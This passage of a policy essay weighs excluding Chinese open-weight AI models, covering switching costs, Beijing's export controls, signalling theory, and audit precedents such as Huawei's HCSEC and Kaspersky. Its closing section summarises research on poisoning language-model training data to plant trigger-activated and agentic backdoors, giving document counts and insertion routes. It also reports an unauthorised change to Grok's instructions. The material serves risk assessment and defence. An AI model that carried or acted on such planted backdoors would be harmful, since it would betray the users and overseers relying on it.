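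AI models are usually cheaper to replace than telephone equipment. Replacing a model doesn't require sending a crew up a mast, and DoorDash expects to switch most of its uses to other models almost immediately. Companies also replace models often for ordinary reasons. If a company would have changed models next spring anyway, a ban that takes effect then only shortens the list it can choose from. The exception is a model that other products depend on. If Anysphere's customers had built their own tools around Composer 2's behaviour, a new base model could force them to make changes too.

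*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the view of Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, that companies will always ignore security in pursuit of a lower initial cost. His claim is too sweeping, since Anysphere is considering a change before any law requires it. But companies have less reason to plan to stop using Chinese models if they expect taxpayers to pay for the switch, as taxpayers did with Huawei. A government could correct this by announcing early which uses it intends to restrict and saying that it will not compensate companies that wait.

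Users of American models can also be forced to switch suddenly. The June 2026 order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. The National Law Review also describes a presidential directive in February that required federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. A court blocked parts of the government's action a month later. An agency that had replaced a Chinese model with Anthropic's would have had to switch twice. Keeping a second model tested and ready would have made both switches easier.

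## Whether exclusion cedes the open-model ecosystem to China

A company deciding whether to drop Qwen counts only its own costs. Some critics of exclusion also fear a cost to the whole country. If American and European companies abandon Chinese open-weight models, the critics argue, China will dominate the ecosystem around open models, meaning the derivatives, software tools and trained engineers that make a model easier to use. The argument has four premises:

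1. Adoption reinforces itself, because each user who adapts a model or builds a tool for it makes it more useful to the next.
2. Western companies influence this process by taking part in it, and would lose that influence by leaving.
3. No Western open model is good enough to fill the gap.
4. A country whose models everyone builds on gains lasting power.

Barring Chinese models from defence networks is too narrow a step to cede the open-model ecosystem to China. Forbidding American cloud companies to host the models is more likely to do so, because foreign customers could move to Chinese hosts.

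### How widely people use Chinese models

Stanford HAI points out that no source records all use of open-weight models, because anyone with enough computing power can run them privately. In the table of partial measures below, the Hugging Face figures come from Stanford HAI, the worldwide OpenRouter figure from the National Law Review and the American one from Uren.

| Measure | Period | Result | What it misses |
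|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% Chinese, 15.8% American | Whether anyone used the model after downloading it |
| New derivatives on Hugging Face | September 2025 | 63% Chinese | Derivatives that companies keep private |
| Tokens through OpenRouter, worldwide | Mid-2026 | About 61% Chinese | Self-hosted models and direct sales by developers |
| Tokens through OpenRouter, American requests | August 2026 | 60% open-weight, most of them Chinese | The same, and the exact Chinese share |

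The House committees' more recent figure for Chinese models' share of downloads is 41%, which suggests rapid growth unless they counted differently. But downloads don't show how much a model is used, since one download can serve a student for an afternoon or an airline for a year. Derivatives are better evidence that someone has worked with a model, though many are minor variants that hardly anyone uses. Cursor's Composer 2 would not be counted among them because Cursor has not released its weights.

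The House committees warned that data from services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, since it leaves out companies that run the weights themselves. But it also leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which would make the Chinese share look too large. Share of tokens can also differ from share of spending. If Chinese models handled 61% of tokens at a tenth of the other models' price, they would receive about 14% of the spending.

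### Does adoption reinforce itself?

If an engineer in Bangkok trains Alibaba's Qwen model on Thai contracts and publishes the result, the next Thai law firm can start from that version. Alibaba can study what outsiders have built and use the best ideas in its next release. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) describes this as a feedback loop of adoption and improvement. She warns that American companies could lose both users and the ability to set technical standards.

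The history of Meta's Llama suggests the loop is weaker than this implies. Many Chinese laboratories built their early models on Llama, according to Stanford HAI, and Llama was the most downloaded family of open models until Qwen overtook it in September 2025. Llama had the derivatives, tools and experienced engineers, but users still left when better models became available. A good American model could presumably draw users away from Qwen in the same way.

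Luong's other loop may be harder to reverse. Cheap open models help Chinese factories, warehouses and robot makers adopt AI, and their work produces specialised data that can improve later models. American competitors cannot easily copy this data. But the loop depends mainly on China's own industry, and a self-hosted copy of Qwen need not send any data back to Alibaba. Airbnb's choice between Qwen and an American model for answering guests therefore has almost no effect on the loop.

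### What influence would Western companies lose?

American users can improve the tools around a Chinese model, but its developer decides what goes into the next version. The United States has more influence through hosting Chinese models. OpenRouter is American, and Z.ai offers its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If Washington forbade such hosting, as officials considered doing in summer 2026, a Brazilian company that wanted Z.ai's GLM would have more reason to use a Chinese cloud.

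Ceding the open-model ecosystem to China would suit Chinese cloud companies. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Qwen as a funnel that brings customers to Alibaba Cloud. A rule about what American agencies buy does not change foreign customers' choice of host.

Washington also has influence that doesn't depend on using Chinese models. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips. Sharma reports that the government retracted the announcement within a day, amid American pressure.

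### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

The House committees call the spread of Chinese models a "deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". Chinese policy does promote adoption. Luong traces support for open development to a 2017 national AI plan, and the cabinet's August 2025 "AI+ Initiative" made widespread use of AI its central aim. Local governments have offered data centres cheap electricity.

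The developers also have business reasons for releasing open models. Webster suggests that open releases attract investors and talented staff, and that they suit companies with too few chips to serve every user themselves. Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, and Webster thought the most likely reason was that it wanted customers to use its large cloud business. Alibaba then published the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 model but sought a share of the revenue from outside hosts. Luong does not settle whether China chose openness as a strategy or adopted it because American export controls left its developers short of chips.

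If Chinese developers release free models for commercial reasons, they could stop when they find a more profitable plan, whatever Beijing wants. Western users who had built on those models would then be unable to download their successors.

### American open models and the case for exclusion

American open models trailed Chinese ones in December 2025. According to Stanford HAI, 22 models from five Chinese developers ranked above the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers and vote. By late November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini had matched a Chinese model of similar size on one index, but no American open-weight model yet equalled the largest Chinese ones.

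Supporters of exclusion reply that continued use of Chinese models is what cedes the open-model ecosystem to China. Every American company that adapts Kimi is one fewer customer for an American developer considering an open release. If federal agencies and their contractors had to avoid Chinese models, they would form a guaranteed market for domestic ones.

The weakness in this reply is that a ban on Chinese models creates demand for American models, but not necessarily for open ones. A contractor that loses Qwen may buy access to a closed model from OpenAI. Even if it wants to run its own model, it can download an open American one for free, so the developer may earn little from it. The ban also would not apply to a start-up in Jakarta, which would still choose by price and quality.

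Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* identifies a different obstacle, which is that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so a company cannot plan a product around the next one. The leading laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The institute proposes that Congress give laboratories the antitrust protection they want for cooperating against security threats if they promise to release capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. It admits that few models would be both good enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The proposal would at least increase the supply of open models, which a ban does not do directly.

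The House committees recommended both restrictions and a national effort to build up American open models. Uren thinks the national effort is a much better idea, because companies without a good domestic alternative will keep turning to Chinese models. But the two chairmen who issued the report are Republicans, and Democrats will control the next Congress.

Legislators had already taken up the idea. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on 6 September that a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones had moved forward. Its later progress is unclear, and AI bills in general were moving slowly. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 bills the House Science Committee approved in July had reached the House floor by 17 September.

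### Would a Chinese lead bring lasting power?

Sharma compares open-weight models with the telephone networks that Chinese companies built abroad. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5bn in Chinese state credit for a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but the government lost so much bargaining power that it divided the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. In Sharma's view, China gained its power from being the supplier customers had to return to, and it did not need backdoors.

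A model file gives its supplier less leverage, because the user can keep it forever. Suppose a ministry runs an old Chinese model, the next version would be worth $1m a year more to it, and switching to an American model as good as the next version would cost $200,000. If Beijing blocked the next version, the ministry would switch and lose $200,000. If it had built so many tools around the Chinese model that switching would cost $3m, it might keep the old file and forgo $1m in the first year. Beijing's leverage therefore grows as the ministry builds more tools around the model and shrinks as the alternatives improve.

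Sharma thinks the dependence is still shallow. South-East Asian developers have deliberately mixed American and Chinese base models, and adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes only days. She sees signs that the dependence could deepen. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on their chips the day it came out in spring 2026. If popular models came to run best on Chinese chips, a user who wanted to switch models would have to replace hardware too.

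### Beijing's draft export controls

Beijing may itself restrict foreign access to Chinese models. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* reported that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported that the talks covered both open-weight and closed models, and possibly unreleased ones.

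On 16 October two Chinese ministries formally proposed requiring developers to get a licence to export the weights and other core technology of any model that meets one of three tests: it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, it has at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model was known to meet the first test, since the largest had used about a fifth of that much computation. Only four met the second, including Kimi K3. The third is much vaguer, because different rankings produce different top tens.

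The proposal exempts technology that is already public, so Kimi K3's published weights would stay available. How the rules would treat the first release of a new model is less clear. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that open-source technology might qualify for automatic approval, but the details remain unsettled. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or hosted service, so the rules would most affect self-hosting, which best protects a foreign user's data.

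A temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and obtained open-source rights, according to a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The news site The Next Web, which reported this in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), had not independently verified it. In early December, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the wider controls as a proposal. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can.

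The draft weakens the case for relying on Chinese models, because a company that builds on them cannot count on getting the next version. It also makes it harder to argue that Beijing will spread its best models no matter what. If Beijing blocked the strongest releases, foreign developers would have a reason to switch to other countries' models, and China could lose its lead without any Western ban.

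### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Foreign customers already have reason for the same worry about American suppliers. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered in an unpublished letter that no foreign person, anywhere, could use either model without an export licence. According to Outlook India, Anthropic could not immediately verify where its users were, so access stopped worldwide for a time. A second letter on 26 June exempted some "trusted partners". Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt its own AI companies as well as their customers.

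A French bank could reasonably treat this as an origin-based reason to distrust American suppliers. It would have better evidence than there is for Chinese backdoors, because the interruption happened publicly. The harm is different, though. The bank can prepare for a lost service by keeping a second model ready, but a second model does not reveal a backdoor in the first.

An American open-weight model would answer both concerns better than a closed American model or a Chinese open one. The bank could keep the weights whatever the US government decided, and the Chinese government would have no direct power over the developer. Sharma observes that the United States is mostly selling closed models, which create the dependence that foreign governments are trying to escape. Access to later versions of an open model would still depend on American policy. The National Law Review notes that the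 regulations still contain a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models, although the Commerce Department stopped enforcing it in May 2025.

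## The market for lemons and the signals a foreign developer could send

A Chinese developer that has never sabotaged a model, and never intends to, has a strong commercial reason to prove it, because foreign buyers would then no longer need to use its country as a proxy for trustworthiness. Since 1970, economists have studied honest sellers who cannot prove their honesty. How convincing a proof is depends largely on whether a dishonest seller could profitably offer the same one. Most of what a developer could offer today either fails that test or provides little evidence of what its government might later make it do.

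### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows which is which. His main example is used cars. Suppose that cars' values to their owners are evenly distributed between $0 and $2,000, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should be sold, but buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all the cars have the same price.

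At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $600, the better cars leave the market, and the average car left is worth $450 to a buyer. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars sell. If buyers could see quality, every car would sell, at an average gain of $500.

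Akerlof's price mechanism does not carry over to open-weight models, because the weights are usually free and there is no falling price to push good developers out. Quality can still suffer because a developer gains little from taking care. Akerlof observed that when buyers judge a product by the average of its group, the benefit of good quality goes mainly to the group and not to the seller who provided it.

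Suppose one of ten Chinese developers considers spending $2m a year to vet its training data, limit who can alter it and keep records that an investigator could check. If this improved the reputation of Chinese models enough to bring in $5m of foreign business, shared equally among the ten, the developer would receive $0.5m, a net loss of $1.5m. Each of the others would face the same loss, so none would have a financial reason to spend the money, even though each $2m would bring the group $5m.

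A blanket origin rule removes even the $0.5m incentive in the market it closes, because a Chinese developer is excluded however careful it is. Coate and Loury found the same loss of incentive among workers who expected employers to doubt them. The larger the closed market, the more this matters. A developer barred only from American defence networks can still win a hotel chain's business by being careful, so a narrow rule preserves most of the reward for care that a general ban would remove.

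Having no rule also fails to reward developers for taking care. If buyers cannot detect backdoors and ignore origin, an American developer that spends $2m on precautions gets no more credit than one that spends nothing. An origin rule would bring some of the excluded firms' customers to American developers, whether or not they were careful.

Akerlof's sellers also know what they are selling, whereas an AI developer may not know whether an outsider has poisoned its training data, so even its sincere assurance has limited value. Two of Akerlof's remedies work poorly here. Brand names help because customers can punish a bad product by not buying again, but they cannot punish well-known brands such as DeepSeek and Qwen for backdoors they have not found. Guarantees move the risk from buyer to seller, but the MIT and Apache licences common among open models leave it with the user, because they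 supply the weights "as is" without any warranty, whether the model is American or Chinese.

### Spence's condition

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence asked when a seller can avoid being judged by the group average. He used the term "indices" for observable traits that people cannot change, and gave nationality as a possible example. He used "signals" for observable traits that people can change by spending money, time or effort, such as education.

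In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost the less able workers y and the more able only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker nets 2 − y* by studying and 1 by not studying, so they are better off not studying if y* is above 1. A more able worker nets 2 − y*/2 by studying, so they are better off studying if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two kinds of worker. If education cost everyone the same, all or none of them would study, and the employer would learn nothing about who is more able.

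However expensive a signal is, it distinguishes trustworthy developers from untrustworthy ones only if it costs the untrustworthy ones more. Suppose that access to a restricted market is worth $20m, an audit costs any developer $5m, and a developer caught with a backdoor loses $100m. An honest developer gains $15m by accepting the audit. If the audit has a 30% chance of finding a backdoor, a saboteur expects to lose $15m and doesn't apply. If the chance is only 5%, the saboteur expects to gain $10m and applies too. With these figures, the audit deters saboteurs only if its chance of finding a backdoor exceeds 15%.

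A state can also pay its saboteur's costs. In the 30% case, a secret subsidy of $20m would turn the expected loss of $15m into a gain of $5m. Such subsidies, which the workers in Spence's model do not receive, make state-backed sabotage harder to screen out than ordinary dishonesty.

Spence found two further problems that apply to procurement. First, raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 adds to the burden on abler workers without sorting workers more accurately. Second, two groups with the same abilities can permanently face different requirements. An agency that demands more paperwork from Chinese developers than from American ones should therefore be able to say what problems the extra paperwork would reveal. Employers in Spence's model also learn each worker's productivity some time after hiring, whereas buyers of AI models may never get the information they need to correct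 their judgments.

### Publishing the data and proving the training

A developer could publish its training data and code, as the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does for its OLMo models. But a saboteur could remove any doctored examples before release, so publication proves little unless someone also shows that the released data produced the model's weights.

Publishing training data may even be harder for an honest developer than for a saboteur, the reverse of what a useful signal requires. Publication helps rivals and invites copyright claims. It would also be awkward for a developer that trained on an American model's answers, as US agencies allege six Chinese companies did. Such a developer might refuse to publish despite being honest with its customers, while a saboteur that had cleaned up its dataset and had nothing else to hide could publish easily.

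Reproducible training would let an auditor check that a model's weights came from the declared data. The simplest method is to train the model again and compare the results, but this doubles the cost of training, and large runs rarely give identical numbers twice because chips add numbers in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding. A cheaper method has the developer save copies of the model during training and publish a digital fingerprint of each copy and the data used. An auditor repeats some randomly chosen stretches of training and checks that the results are close enough. If the developer used undeclared data in one stretch out of 1,000, repeating 50 would give the auditor a 5% chance of picking that stretch.

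Cryptography could in principle prove the same thing without revealing the data. Researchers have demonstrated such proofs of training on models far smaller than Kimi K3, but the proofs require too much computing to be practical for a model of its size. The chips could also sign a record of what they ran. A buyer would then have to trust the chipmaker, and a record signed by Huawei's chips would not reassure anyone who fears Beijing's power over Chinese companies.

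All these methods show which data produced the weights, but not that the data is harmless, so an auditor might still have to recognise a few hundred doctored documents among many millions. The methods' great advantage is that once a developer proves how it trained a particular file, no later order from Beijing can undo the proof, though the next version would need a new one.

### Audits, Huawei and Kaspersky

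An outside auditor with full access could go further by interviewing engineers, reading internal messages and examining versions of the model that the developer never released. The best-documented precedent is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre, whose staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 it was overseen by a board with the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters.

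The HCSEC Oversight Board told the government in its *2016 Annual Report* that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". By 2018 it could offer "only limited assurance", according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) then reported no material progress on the faults it had raised.

The faults were mostly bad engineering. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the centre found insecure code, default passwords and an operating system that was going out of support. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects. That judgement is not proof, because a deliberate flaw is easy to hide among many ordinary ones.

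Establishing that the inspected product was the one in use took years. In 2018 the NCSC wanted the centre to be able to match the source code it held to the software running in British networks, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. During 2019 the centre did this for eight product builds, but each match was a special project, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep it up. Huawei had meanwhile supplied four operators with five versions of its 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each version.

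An open-weight model makes part of verification much easier. Anyone can check that a downloaded file has the same fingerprint as the one an auditor examined, and every customer can use that same file. But auditors cannot read weights the way they read source code, so even with complete access to a model's files, they may have little chance of detecting hidden behaviour.

The centre's experience also shows which powers an auditor needs. When it found a flaw of national significance in 2019, it delayed giving Huawei the full details so that British operators could protect themselves first. An AI auditor would need the same right, because Chinese rules can require a company to report flaws to the government within two days. An auditor also needs to choose what it examines, because a developer that can steer it away from a product can pass an audit without being trustworthy. The HCSEC Oversight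 Board's *Annual Report 2021* complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

American sanctions then made the audits harder. As Huawei replaced American components, the NCSC became concerned that it could no longer give enough assurance about some new products, and advised operators to stop buying them. In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027, although the centre had not reported finding a Chinese backdoor.

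The annual reports never addressed the main worry of Huawei's critics. IT World Canada noted that the board, "as usual", did not deal with allegations that China's intelligence law left Huawei open to government pressure. Finding good code in one version would not have shown what Huawei might add in a later update. Inspecting every update would have given some protection, but with 40 staff the centre aimed to evaluate each relevant product only once every two years.

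Being open also hurt Huawei's reputation. In its response to the 2019 report, Huawei pointed out that the centre examined only Huawei's products and asked that other suppliers face similar tests. The complaint was self-interested but sound. British operators learned much about Huawei's flaws but had no comparable reports on its rivals, so they could not tell whether Huawei was worse. If buyers punish the only supplier that allows inspection, other suppliers will refuse it.

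Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, had even less success. In 2017 the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its products from their systems. From 2018 the company opened transparency centres, beginning in Zurich, where customers and officials could inspect its source code and updates. It also moved much of its data processing to Switzerland and commissioned outside audits. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned it from selling its antivirus software to Americans and from updating existing copies after late September.

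The department cited Russia's cyber capabilities and its power to direct the company, and concluded that only a complete ban would remove the risk. Kaspersky replied that the decision rested on theoretical concerns and that it had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products. Both positions make sense. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives constant updates, so Moscow could have ordered an update that quickly made an earlier inspection worthless. A similar inspection of a downloaded model would remain valid as long as the customer kept the same file.

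### Relocation, ownership and Project Texas

Moving a company abroad reduces its home government's power over the people who build the model, which an audit cannot do. To be convincing, the move would have to include the engineers, the computers and control of the company, not just its registered address. This would be extremely expensive for a large developer, although a start-up might manage it.

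Beijing can also obstruct a developer that tries to leave China. The AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules, including export controls. The licensing system that Beijing proposed in October 2026 could give it another way to stop a developer from taking its best technology abroad. Even after a developer has moved, the state might pressure relatives or staff who stayed behind.

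TikTok tried to gain some of the benefits of relocation while remaining under the ownership of ByteDance, its Chinese parent. Under Project Texas, it stored American users' data on servers run by the American company Oracle, created a separate American subsidiary to control access to the data, and arranged for Oracle to inspect its code. TikTok told a court that it had spent more than $2bn on these measures. But the Justice Department argued that TikTok still relied on ByteDance's engineers in China, and that Oracle would need about three years to review roughly two billion lines of code. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, and the courts upheld the law.

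The $2bn was a poor separating signal despite its size. ByteDance would have paid roughly the same whether it meant to obey Beijing or resist, because either way it wanted to keep the American market. The useful parts of the plan were those that would have taken decisions away from ByteDance, such as Oracle's control of the servers, and their value depended on how well Oracle could check code written in China.

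A sale in January 2026 reduced ByteDance's share of TikTok's American business to just under 20%. For an AI developer, changing owners has the same weakness as changing address if the work stays in the same place. Even if American investors bought all of Moonshot, Chinese officials could still give orders to its engineers while they worked in Beijing.

### Bonds and openness about faults

The developer could post a financial bond by depositing, say, $100m with a bank outside China, and would lose the money if an agreed tribunal found a backdoor in its model. At 5% interest, this would cost an honest developer $5m a year. A saboteur would expect to lose another $10m a year if there were a 10% chance each year that someone would find and prove a backdoor. The bond would then meet Spence's condition if the market were worth between $5m and $15m a year.

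No open-weight developer routinely posts such a bond with its releases, and the terms would be difficult to write. Some triggers arise by accident, so a bond that was forfeited regardless of intent would punish honest developers, while one that required proof of intent might never pay out. The bond would work best against a careless company or a dishonest employee whom the company could have supervised. A state that valued access to a defence network at $1bn could reimburse the developer for the lost bond. The bond would remain in force after a later secret order, but it would only partly compensate the victims.

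A developer could send a less costly signal by publishing its own bad test results, paying outsiders who find faults and promising not to sue them. Some developers already publish unwelcome information, as Z.ai did about GLM-5.3's cyber ability, but few models from leading Chinese companies have any published safety test results. Publishing them would help buyers tell careful developers from careless ones, since a careless developer has more bad results to reveal. It would do little to expose saboteurs, who could disclose every weakness except the one they planted. If China's restrictions on telling foreigners about software flaws cover weaknesses in models, the Chinese government could also limit such disclosures at any time.

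### Can a firm answer a fear about its government?

The earlier estimate of p, the probability of hidden harm, used five invented figures. Evidence of a developer's good character mainly affects one of them, the 80% chance that the developer would comply with an order. If a developer's record convinced a buyer that this chance was 60%, p would fall only from 0.001 to 0.00075. For a company that had moved out of Beijing's reach, the chance might be 10%, which would lower p to 0.000125.

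A developer can reduce fear of its government by making an order to sabotage its models harder to carry out, but not by showing that it is honest. It can make such an order harder to carry out by moving people and control abroad, or by submitting to an audit that would probably expose sabotage, since a state has less reason to order sabotage that outsiders would find. Proof of how a particular model file was trained limits the danger to orders given before the file was finished.

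A foreign developer's government can sometimes send a signal too. For years China did not let American inspectors fully examine the audit files of Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges, and the companies could not overrule it. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in their shares if the refusal continued. Chinese officials signed an agreement in August 2022, and that December the inspectors reported complete access for the first time. The threat worked partly because the law stated exactly what would prevent a ban.

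Beijing might similarly let foreign auditors into its AI developers if access to a large enough market depended on it. But opening a set of accounts was a much smaller concession than giving up the power to issue secret orders would be. Beijing could also promise never to order a backdoor, but it could secretly break that promise without penalty.

### Ways off the list

An origin rule can still give developers some reward for care if it offers them a way out of the restriction. The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), a bill from the Republican Rick Scott and the Democrat Gary Peters, would require a federal council to list AI from foreign adversaries and update the list at least every 180 days. Agencies would only have to "review and consider" listed products for exclusion and removal, although FedScoop described the bill as a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. The bill allows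 exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions.

The bill lets the owner of a listed product seek its removal by certifying, with supporting information, that a foreign adversary did not produce or develop it. The council reviews the evidence and may remove the product if it agrees. This procedure would correct a mistake about where a model came from, but it would not help a Chinese developer that published its data, passed an audit and posted a bond, because none of these changes who made the model. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) used the same test. PolicySoup's *H.R. 4142 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the House version of the bill as still in committee.

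Relocation could take a company outside the bill's scope, depending on who owns it. The bill treats a company as a foreign adversary entity if it has its headquarters or main place of business in an adversary country, or if people or companies based there together own at least 20% of it. A developer that moved to Singapore with ten Chinese funds each holding 2.5% would still be covered. The bill is also loosely drafted. Its removal test refers to a "foreign adversary", which it defines as a country, rather than to the broader "foreign adversary entity". The definitions also formally apply to a different section from the one that creates the list. A private Chinese company could argue that it is not a "foreign adversary" because it is not a country, though the sponsors are very unlikely to have intended that reading.

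A list based on conduct gives a company more to contest. When the Pentagon named the electronics maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company in January 2021, Xiaomi sued. A judge found the evidence too weak and suspended the restrictions, and the Pentagon agreed that May to remove Xiaomi from the list. A developer listed for its military contracts could end them or show that they never existed. But a conduct-based list would miss a company with a clean record that later received its first secret order.

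A better exemption would apply to a specific model file and use. An agency could admit a Chinese model for a restricted task if the developer had proved how it trained that file, an auditor free to choose what to examine had found nothing, and the agency ran the file without accepting updates. A new version would have to qualify again. This would reward developers that met the requirements, without requiring anyone to certify that Beijing will never issue an order.

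Officials would need an exit that is neither too easy nor purely nominal. If a certificate were enough, a state-backed front company would obtain one. If the decision were entirely at the council's discretion, its members would have little reason to remove anyone, because the public would blame them for admitting a model that turned out to have a backdoor but would never notice a sound one they kept out. If the conditions were published in advance and each refusal came with written reasons, a careful developer could at least judge whether the $2m was worth spending.

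## False assurance about domestic models

An exclusion list based on national origin covers Chinese developers that take every available precaution and omits American developers that take none. An American developer's absence from the list means only that the Chinese government probably could not order it to plant a backdoor. Doctored training data, a disloyal employee or a hacked supplier could still have introduced one into its models. Some buyers will nevertheless treat the developer's absence from the list as evidence that its models are safe.

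If domestic models are less risky, passing an origin rule is some evidence of safety. Suppose the risk is 0.001 in a foreign model and 0.0004 in a domestic one. A buyer who knew only that a model was equally likely to be foreign or domestic would put its risk at 0.0007, and should lower that to 0.0004 on learning that it was domestic. It would be a mistake to treat the lower figure as zero, because the defence network in the earlier example could tolerate an extra risk of only one in 100,000, and 0.0004 is 40 times that.

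### Poisoned training data

The most systematic evidence here concerns doctored text that outsiders slip into training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this text an attacker would need. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

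Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random word fragments. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

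The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but of little use to a spy. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing flawed code. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they kept training a backdoored model on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened.

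An attacker must also get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of doing this through public comments on web pages, using simulations to avoid affecting real sites. Only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, and developers' filters would remove most of those pages. They estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would reach the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. A state with automated accounts could manage that, though it would be a lot for a prankster.

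Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text and then used only clean data to turn them into agents. Some of the agents still carried out the attacker's command when its trigger appeared, and ordinary tests of ability did not reveal this. The attack was much weaker with less poisoned text, working on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents.

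The two studies found opposite effects of model size. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over a rival, and found that larger models kept less of this bias after later training, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. The studies tested different behaviours, and all the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is unclear which pattern a developer of frontier models should expect.

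Developers in both countries train on the public web, so this risk largely cancels out when a buyer compares p with q. But a buyer that has excluded every Chinese model still faces the risk.

### Employees, suppliers and owners

An employee would not need to go through the web, and Souly and colleagues note that contractors who supply examples for later training are another possible route for an attacker. Even a security company can employ someone disloyal. In November 2025, Uren reported in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that CrowdStrike, which had tested DeepSeek's code, had fired an employee for passing information to a hacking group.

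That was a leak, but someone has also tampered with an American AI product. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the standing instructions that the chatbot receives with each conversation. The change did not alter the weights, and users noticed it almost at once because it affected so many answers. A change that took effect only in response to a trigger could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

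The best-known compromise of a domestic supplier involved ordinary software. SolarWinds, a Texas company, made a network management program that many US government agencies used. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian state hackers had added malicious code to its updates, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. SolarWinds would have passed a rule based on national origin. Sabotaging an AI model this way would be harder, because the hackers would have to train the behaviour they wanted into the model instead of adding lines to a program. But AI developers rely on plenty of outside software and data that hackers could try to tamper with.

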